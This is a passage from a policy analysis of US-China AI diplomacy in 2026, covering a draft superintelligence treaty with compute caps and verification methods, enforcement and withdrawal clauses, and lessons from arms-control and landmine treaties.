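AI differs most from the earlier cases in its cost to governments. Battleships and missiles strained government budgets, so rivals saved money by limiting them, and a finance minister in 1922 had good reason to support the Washington Treaty. Private investors pay for most AI development, and governments expect it to bring growth and tax revenue, so a finance minister today would probably oppose a cap on it.

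That leaves fear, which the two leaders describe differently. Xi talks about guarding against safety risks. Trump told the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in November that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. A serious accident could quickly change these views. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led within a year to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests, although limits on the missiles themselves took another decade.

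The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only between rivals that don't need it. START I partly supports this, because the big cuts came once the Cold War was ending. The ABM Treaty is a better counterexample than the naval treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were still preparing for war with each other, but they accepted limits on missile defenses because each expected a race to build them would leave it worse off.

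### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) describes a "candid and constructive" discussion in which the two sides compared their approaches to safety. The Americans were technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, while the United States saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk.

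In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy, and there was no public sign that China planned anything else. But China had not said so as clearly before, and it is easier to hold a government to a position it has stated. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by the time they were preparing new talks in 2026. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the talks as modest.

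When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned technology issues. China announced the dialogue after Trump had left.

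#### The September channel

The first US-China AI dialogue under Trump took place in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to an analyst quoted by ThePrint, the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Much of American policy is voluntary, which makes that concern awkward for Washington to answer.

At the end of Xi's visit, the United States and China published nearly identical promises to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said the next exchange would happen "by" November, while China called it artificial intelligence and said "in" November. Their armed forces also agreed to sign a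 memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), but the memorandum is not specifically about AI.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the promises left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. This matters because a company that loses control of a model may want to keep that secret, and so may its government. If each government decides for itself what counts as an incident, it can stay silent without breaking its promise.

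By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would use the coming APEC meetings to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

#### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the APEC summit. China published its account the same day, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and the White House published *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026) the next day. Trump and Bessent made the strongest claims about AI when speaking to journalists. Trump's remarks are in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*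 (2026), and Bessent's are in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

| Statement | Form | What it contained on AI |
|---|---|---|
| China's account, 19 November | Published | Xi said the two countries should coordinate more on safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| White House fact sheet, 20 November | Published | No agreement on military AI |
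| Trump's press conference, 20 November | Spoken | He and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", with no details or date |
| Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | Spoken | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that the military agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. China's published account records one joint decision to draw up an action plan, but the plan covers the whole US-China relationship. The account's sentence on AI describes what Xi thought the two countries should do. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, treats that sentence as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, which is more than Xinhua's English text supports.

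Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways that mean different things. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would seem to cover a drone choosing its target. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would let AI pick every target once a general had ordered an invasion. It would require no change, because armed forces already launch major operations only on human orders.

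The first version would be a real limit, but American conduct elsewhere makes it hard to believe the government meant it. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, and they had reportedly helped remove the clause requiring a human check on targets preselected by AI. A government that had just accepted the first version would have had little reason to oppose that clause.

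Trump's guardrails are even less defined. On the day he met Xi, he had told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible because a deal between two presidents is not global regulation, and Trump may prefer arrangements he controls personally. He may also have meant little more by guardrails than the dialogue and channel he had already agreed to in September.

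#### What either country must now do differently

At most, the United States and China must hold talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, a term they have not defined. They have not promised to stop, delay or test any model, or agreed on a limit on training compute. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither government was known to be handing to a machine. Nothing the two governments have published together requires anything of developers such as OpenAI or Moonshot.

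The incident channel could still be valuable. If a Chinese model escaped into American networks, a quick call might stop Washington from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a channel helps governments manage a race without requiring them to slow down.

News from December has so far been about American companies. On 3 December the Trump administration met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January. These are the most specific deadlines covered here, but they come from the American government's arrangement with American companies, and China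 promised nothing in return. They might eventually help address the Chinese complaint that American regulation is weak.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The main business is extending their trade truce, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, and a former Chinese diplomat quoted there does not expect much substantive progress.

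### Pressure to slow down together

Some of the strongest support for a joint limit comes from within the companies it would restrict. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to agree on than a slowdown itself. If governments wait until they want a slowdown before working out how to check compliance, they may be too late.

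In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, sets out what he thinks American legislation should contain. The government would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and have the power to block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

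Amodei also accepts that the American lead over China limits how far the United States can slow down alone. If each waiting period delays American companies by its full length and China does not slow down at all, an eight-month lead covers four 60-day waits or two 90-day waits. A lead of 93 days, the shortest of the recent estimates, covers only one wait of either length. The United States might be able to wait longer than this, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and might slow down somewhat if new ones arrived later. Any further delay under his proposal would need Chinese cooperation or a larger lead.

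Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible, partly through tighter controls on chips. Qian objects that this goal has no stopping point, because American officials can always find some measure on which China seems to be catching up. "Get ahead first" then becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. I would add that, if the history above is any guide, the policies that give the United States time to slow its own development also make a joint limit harder to negotiate.

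 The new American chip rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi, and China answered that week's measures by threatening to retaliate.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wanted rules to protect it from competitors. Anthropic can afford auditors more easily than a start-up can, and tighter chip controls would hurt its Chinese rivals. But the waiting period would hurt the company with the strongest model most, and that is often Anthropic, so self-interest does not explain the whole plan.

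Others think Amodei asks for too little. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Researchers outside government have drafted a US-China agreement on superintelligence. Bessent, by contrast, says the American lead is itself the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

The pressure for naval limits worked in 1921 because Congress paid for the battleships and could stop paying. AI companies raise their own money, so Congress can't slow them that way, and campaigners for a slowdown need a new law. The closest equivalent to the tired taxpayers of 1921 may be the voters of both parties who opposed unlimited data center construction in the November midterm elections. Trump advised their communities to make the companies pay and let them build, according to KJZZ.

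## Checking compliance, punishing breach and leaving

The AI accords that include both the United States and China have not needed inspectors, because none of them limits anything an inspector could measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have written the most detailed text for an accord that would need inspectors, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and want to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They concede that no government is ready to sign such a text. It is still a useful test case because its fifteen articles set out, in treaty language, what a demanding agreement would have to contain.

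### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft sets limits on the number of operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of an existing model | Banned |

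The cap is low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, released in December 2024. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train successors on the same scale.

Each party would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into buildings open to inspectors. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running continuously, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Parties would update a register of their chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center.

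The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much cheaper to train, spread training across small scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, stays legal. In the United States, such a ban would raise problems under free-speech law. The nearest precedent is a 1946 statute that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the statute is constitutional.

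A council of the United States and China would run the agreement by consensus, though it could admit other members later. Either country could therefore block any decision, including one to inspect its own territory. If both agreed to a surprise inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, but it could still reject individual inspectors. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

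*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead proposes a council with 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A simple majority can order an inspection anywhere, so other governments could send inspectors to a data center in Texas over American objections. This rule is stronger on paper, but the American response to the International Criminal Court suggests that the United States would refuse to join. The two-member council would have less power over the leading states, but they would be more likely to take part.

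#### What each leading state would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. American companies could keep running their existing models, so the lead would not vanish immediately. But the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's known AI supercomputing capacity, could no longer use that advantage to build better models. Nvidia would have to stop designing more efficient AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their main way of competing.

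China would give up the chance to catch up in both models and chipmaking. Its engineers could not work on better ways of making AI chips, and its companies could import chipmaking machines only with the American council member's approval. China would also have to let American officials interview its researchers and accept that other parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers. In return it would get an equal vote on the council, which is more than Washington has offered it in any AI accord. Both countries would have to let the other check their military data centers, although the draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

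Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because only parties could own large groups of AI chips or make new ones. Outsiders could still rent computing power in monitored data centers, at least at first. A state that pursued superintelligence anyway would face trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If those failed, any party could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, and the other parties would promise not to treat this as aggression. The draft has no plan for the United States or China refusing to join, because Scher and colleagues think no agreement would be viable without both.

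### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that verification involves two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing work a developer declares is what it did, and make sure that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether on known chips or hidden ones.

Known chips are easier to monitor than hidden ones. Inspectors can count them, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes them. They can then compare how much work the chips could have done with how much the owner can explain. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a data center with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. If inspectors could account for 90% of that, the remainder would still be enough for two training runs at the draft's cap. To rule out a single hidden run, they would have to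 account for more than 96% of the month's work, or about 99.7% of the year's work if the developer spread the run over a year. A higher cap would require much less precision. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations, accounting for 68% of the year's work would be enough.

Developers could explain their work by keeping a record of every computing job. Inspectors would rerun a sample of those jobs in a data center that both Washington and Beijing trusted and check whether the results matched. This would expose code and model weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, unless the center was extremely secure. Building a center that both governments trusted would also be hard.

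*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cruder method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data center into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that pods exchange when they train a model together. Cameras and occasional visits would show whether anyone had changed the cables. This partly answers McBride and Thierer's objection that inspectors would need deep access to models and code. But the slow connections would hamper services that handle images or video, and better training methods might get around the restriction. The method also fits a high cap better than a low one, because a single pod of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations on its own in about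 three months.

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Available now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected log of what it does | No | The maker or owner may tamper with it, and insecure older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
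| Sensors | Meters measure power use and other physical signs of activity | No | Nobody has solved some of the technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Mostly | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and engineers | Mostly | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Yes | It is hard to prove a finding to third parties |

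The value of several layers comes from their independence. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, and those chances were independent, at least one would succeed with probability

1 − (0.6)³ ≈ 78%.

The true figure would probably be lower, because a government that keeps its engineers quiet is also harder for other states to spy on. Baker and colleagues also note that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. This would make each leading state's veto over inspections less damaging.

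Scher and Thiergart thought that governments could set up chip registers, count chips and visit data centers within a year of deciding to do so. They expected other methods to take longer:

- Chips that reveal their location by how quickly they answer signals from known servers would take two to four years.
- A sealed box holding an existing chip and a second processor to monitor it would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit.
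- Security built into the AI chips themselves would take perhaps three to five years.

Those estimates date from November 2024, so some of this technology could have been nearly ready by now if governments had paid for it. But in *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) still calls for monitoring technology that goes beyond prototypes and demonstrations and can withstand attack by a state.

Hidden chips are harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data center with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000, since both need a lot of electricity. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s could break the draft's cap in 12 days. The verification layers Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips running for months, so they would not reliably catch this.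 Governments could probably use existing methods to police the very largest training runs, but they probably could not enforce a cap as low as 10²⁴ against a state determined to cheat.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

Better algorithms weaken a cap even if everyone obeys it. If a cap allows *C* operations and efficiency rises by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it permits what would originally have taken

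*C* × *gᵗ*.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations and efficiency rises sixfold each year. After two years, developers can stay within the cap and still build models that would once have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations, or 36 times the cap.

Researchers disagree about *g*. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60, and the choice makes a large difference to how long a cap lasts.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a fixed cap permits after two years | Time until a cap of 10²⁴ permits what once took 10²⁶ |
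|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times as much | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times as much | 1.1 years |

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold.

A cap of 10²⁶ might also be too high to constrain some developers. DeepSeek's V3 used only about 3% of that amount, so the cap would not have affected its training, yet Scher and colleagues still put the model near the state of the art in August 2025. Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at the same number, which then looked well above what anyone had used.

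The same arithmetic applies to the number of chips that can go unmonitored. After two years of sixfold annual gains, 16 H100s could do what 576 could do at the start. To keep the original level of control, inspectors would have to monitor anything at least as powerful as half an H100, which would include many ordinary computers.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computing. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work, so governments could interview many of those hundreds. But restricting human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of this on a dangerous scale, so the draft lets companies keep running them. Developers have since given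 their models a growing share of AI research, so governments signing a treaty now might have to monitor what existing models do as well as how companies train new ones.

The alternative is to keep lowering the cap. Under the draft, the head of its technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore weaken the agreement and give its developers more room by withholding approval and waiting for better algorithms. It would not have to propose a higher cap, break the treaty or leave it.

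### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

Detecting a violation is of limited use if nothing happens afterward. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first statistical review of treaties across all fields. One of them told Nautilus, in *Do international treaties work?*, that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine their results.

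In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarize the team's finding that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments wanted from them. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

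This is discouraging for anyone designing an AI agreement around inspections, but the evidence has serious limits. Poirier and Hoffman want better studies. Governments may put enforcement clauses in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the clauses look more effective than they are. An average for security treaties can hide one that worked, and the evidence on nuclear weapons suggests that the NPT did restrain some of its members. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, which excludes SALT, START and any pact between Washington and Beijing alone. Oversight may still be necessary even if it does little by itself, because governments cannot expel a member for a breach that nobody has noticed.

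Trade agreements probably have an advantage over most other treaties, because a country that breaks them can lose something it wants, such as market access. The draft on superintelligence imitates this by reserving large groups of AI chips for parties. The threat of losing them would be serious for Brazil or Indonesia, but weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, and against China, which already cannot buy the best American ones and is building its own industry.

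#### A superpower that cheated

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has neither inspectors nor a usable penalty. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and it entered into force in 1975. The Soviet Union ratified it and then expanded a huge secret biological weapons program, partly under the cover of a civilian biotechnology organization.

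In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach but could not prove one, and the convention's main remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons program, defected to Britain and described it. Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. Finke cites this as a rare case of a party confessing to a breach.

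The convention failed to stop the Soviet Union, and it probably had little to do with the United States' better record. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty to sign.

The Soviet case gives some support for relying on human sources, since a defector revealed more than outsiders had learned in over a decade of suspicion. But he came forward 14 years after the treaty took effect, and the American lead in AI is three to eight months. A large training run would be easier to notice than a laboratory, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of power. Banned research into better algorithms is much closer to the Soviet case, because a few dozen people could do it in an ordinary office with a plausible civilian purpose, and the result would fit on a memory stick.

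#### Who could punish the United States or China

The Security Council could not punish the United States or China for a breach, because both have a veto there. Either could also block a finding against itself in the draft's own council, which needs consensus to find that a party has broken the rules. A state could still act alone, and the draft cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents for using force against a dangerous program. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do. The draft includes a clause asking the attacked state not to retaliate, but it is very hard to imagine a government trusting that clause enough to bomb a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

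The rival leading state could impose sanctions or try sabotage, but its simplest response would be to stop complying as well. In the two-builder model, this threat is enough to keep both sides complying if each detects cheating before the other gains a lasting lead. Finke expects reputation to be a great power's main reason to comply, since the material penalties would be small. Reputation may matter somewhat to Washington and Beijing, but it did not stop the Soviet program.

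Scher and colleagues mention a stronger possibility that they left out of their text. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's data centers that could permanently disable the chips there. Or new chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licenses. Such a penalty would need no court or army. But each government would be giving its main rival the power to turn off a growing part of its economy, and a false alarm or political quarrel could trigger it. Each would also have to trust hardware that does not yet exist in a form secure against the other's spies.

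### Leaving the agreement and relaxing it

If the main penalty for cheating is that the other side leaves, a lot depends on how quickly it can do so.

| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | No reason needed, but no exit before the end of 1936 |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | The state must cite extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The state must cite extraordinary events |
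| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Twelve months | The state must cite extraordinary events and give up its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines |
| Finke, 2026 | Four months | The state must cite extraordinary events |

Finke assumes an agreement among China and the members of NATO that caps training compute, and proposes that countries give four months' notice before leaving it. He chose that period in case a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data center for them. The fastest construction of such a center so far took about four months, so countries that gave notice the day building began would be free to respond when it opened. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study he uses had shorter notice periods. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building a frontier model, he would leave out the right to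 withdraw.

That reasoning is sound for the case he describes, but a leading state might instead leave to get ahead of the other one. It would already have its data centers and could spend the four months assembling data, hiring researchers and planning the training run. Its rival could use the same four months to prepare, which is some protection. The notice period would still protect the two leading states better against newcomers than against each other.

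The twelve months in the draft by Scher and colleagues give the remaining parties more time, and the duty to surrender chips is meant to make leaving pointless. A small country might have to comply, but to leave lawfully, the United States would have to let China supervise while it shipped its large groups of chips abroad or destroyed them. A president who wanted to leave so that the country could race would not do this. If a leading state refused, the clause would mostly make it clear that the agreement was over.

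#### When the limit should rise

Finke mainly asks how an agreement could end because it had succeeded. He reviewed eight older treaties, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defense, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set out when its goal would be met and its limits could lapse. Most dealt only with states that wanted to leave early. For an AI agreement, he looks for "relaxation conditions" that would let the parties raise the cap step by step as the danger receded.

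A good test for when to lift the limits is hard to find. A panel of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with its judgment or resent handing it such power. The parties could wait for a long period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. They could also require models to resist attempts to make them produce harmful material. In one public challenge of this kind, several testers found methods within five days that worked on all ten test cases, so a model that had looked fairly safe in earlier testing would have failed. Scher and colleagues would want several things before lifting their limits, including years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and a consensus that the alignment methods work.

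Finke therefore proposes to set the limits first and choose the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years while a new organization worked out when the cap could rise. If the parties still disagreed on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He borrows the idea from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they accepted specific cuts. Unlike that convention, his agreement would have binding limits from the start, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

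A fixed term should make it easier for a government to sign, since it would not give up its freedom of action forever. But it would also favor any government that wanted the limits to end, which could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. Companies could stockpile chips and data in the last year, a problem Finke recognizes. At a sixfold gain each year, a fixed cap would permit nearly 7,800 times as much after five years as it did at the start. Finke accepts that a compute limit slows AI without stopping it, but at that rate the agreement could lose most of its effect well before anyone voted on whether to relax it.

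### Whether governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Most of these problems get harder with time, and Barnett argues that some may become impossible to solve. Governments might one day want to stop AI development and find that they no longer can. Barnett lists 15 developments that could cause this and sorts them by how easily governments could undo them.

| How hard to undo | Developments |
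|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can spread by itself |
| Difficult | Chips too widespread to find; new chip factories that nobody tracks; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; economic dependence on AI; a less favorable balance of power between states |
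| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; the political influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; lack of credible penalties |

His central point is that developers need far more hardware to train a model than to run it. Training the most capable models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run one copy. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on large data centers until a dangerous model exists, but after that they also have to watch every small group of chips that could run it. Deleting the model would not remove this need, because no government could prove to another that it had destroyed every copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

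Barnett works at the same institute as Scher and shares his view of the danger, so his paper should not count as independent support for the draft. But a reader who thinks the danger is much smaller could still accept this part of the argument, because it concerns what governments will be able to do, not what they ought to do. The argument is weakest on timing, since Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or which model could not safely exist. Without such a threshold, someone could say every year that time to act was about to run out. He answers that this uncertainty is a reason to act early, which is persuasive for cheap measures and less so for expensive ones.

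Most of his recommendations for now are fairly modest compared with a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, pay for research on monitoring, make developers disclose dangerous capabilities, and start exchanging information with their rivals. He also wants them to keep chipmaking concentrated in a few countries, because inspectors can monitor a small number of factories more easily. That advice conflicts with his call for diplomacy with China, which regards controls on chipmaking equipment as an attempt to hold it back. Research on monitoring avoids this conflict, because China would need reliable ways to check on American data centers at least as much as the United States would need to check on Chinese ones.

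## Pressure on leading states that do not join

Inspections and exit clauses apply only to states that have joined an agreement, and neither leading state has joined one that limits its AI development. To influence powerful states outside an agreement, governments have banned weapons partly to shame the countries that keep them, refused to trade with non-parties, and set conditions for selling in their markets. A few countries could cut off access to parts of the chip supply chain. None of these methods requires a court that can try citizens of non-member states, as the International Criminal Court can.

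### Weapons bans without the main military powers

In the 1990s governments tried to ban antipersonnel landmines through the consensus forum that now hosts the autonomous weapons talks. When that failed, a group led by Canada negotiated a treaty outside the forum. Its supporters set a deadline, decided by vote and accepted that the main military powers might stay out. Other groups of states later did much the same for nuclear weapons and for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Human Rights Watch recommended this approach for autonomous weapons in 2022.

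| Treaty | Parties | Some of the states outside |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 162 | United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 112 | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel, Ukraine |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

#### What outsiders did about landmines

Landmines are the best evidence that stigma can restrain states that do not join a treaty. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) reports that more than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines and as many as 40 have stopped. Four of those that stopped never joined the Mine Ban Treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. At least nine states outside the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia, formally suspended exports. From its first report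 in 1999 until late 2024, the Monitor did not conclusively document any transfer of these mines between states.

The Monitor also estimates that stocks held by states outside the treaty fell from about 160 million mines in 1999 to perhaps less than 50 million. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a revision to China's figure is almost as large as the decline. The Monitor once estimated China's stock at 110 million, but in 2014 China said it had fewer than 5 million. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to China destroying mines and how much to a poor first estimate.

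The American record is better documented, partly because the policy has changed so often. The Stimson Center counts seven landmine policies since 1996.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Suspends exports of antipersonnel mines |
| 1997 | Stops producing them |
| 2014 | President Obama bans their use outside the Korean Peninsula and rules out new production |
| 2020 | President Trump allows their use anywhere if they can destroy or deactivate themselves |
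| 2022 | President Biden restores most of Obama's limits |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump's defense secretary removes the geographic limits again |

American forces laid 117,634 antipersonnel mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, according to *Understanding Landmines*, by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) counts only one American use of banned mines since then, in Afghanistan in 2002. The US export ban came five years before the treaty, and US production ended in the year governments adopted it, so the treaty itself cannot have started either, though the campaign behind it may have. When Obama banned production in 2014, Senator Patrick Leahy, a supporter of the treaty, said the decision made official what had been informal fact for a decade and a half, Just Security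 reported.

Restraint on mines was also a small sacrifice for an army that mostly fought weaker opponents and controlled the air. The Pentagon changed its policy when it began planning for stronger opponents, and justified the 2020 reversal by citing an "era of strategic competition". In a memo of 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, argues that mines let outnumbered forces hold ground and gives regional commanders the authority to use them.

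Some of the stigma against mines survived. The same memo forbids mines that stay active indefinitely and requires every activated mine to destroy itself within 30 days. These limits are in some respects stricter than the mine rules the United States has accepted. FCNL doubts that they protect civilians, because a government audit found that such mines failed in the Gulf War at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had reported. The treaty seems to have had more influence on which mines the United States will use than on whether it will use them.

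American forces may have scattered mines over Iran in March 2026. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) lists the United States as a possible user, but the passage Common Dreams quotes from the 2026 Landmine Monitor is about antivehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty doesn't prohibit.

#### The members that left

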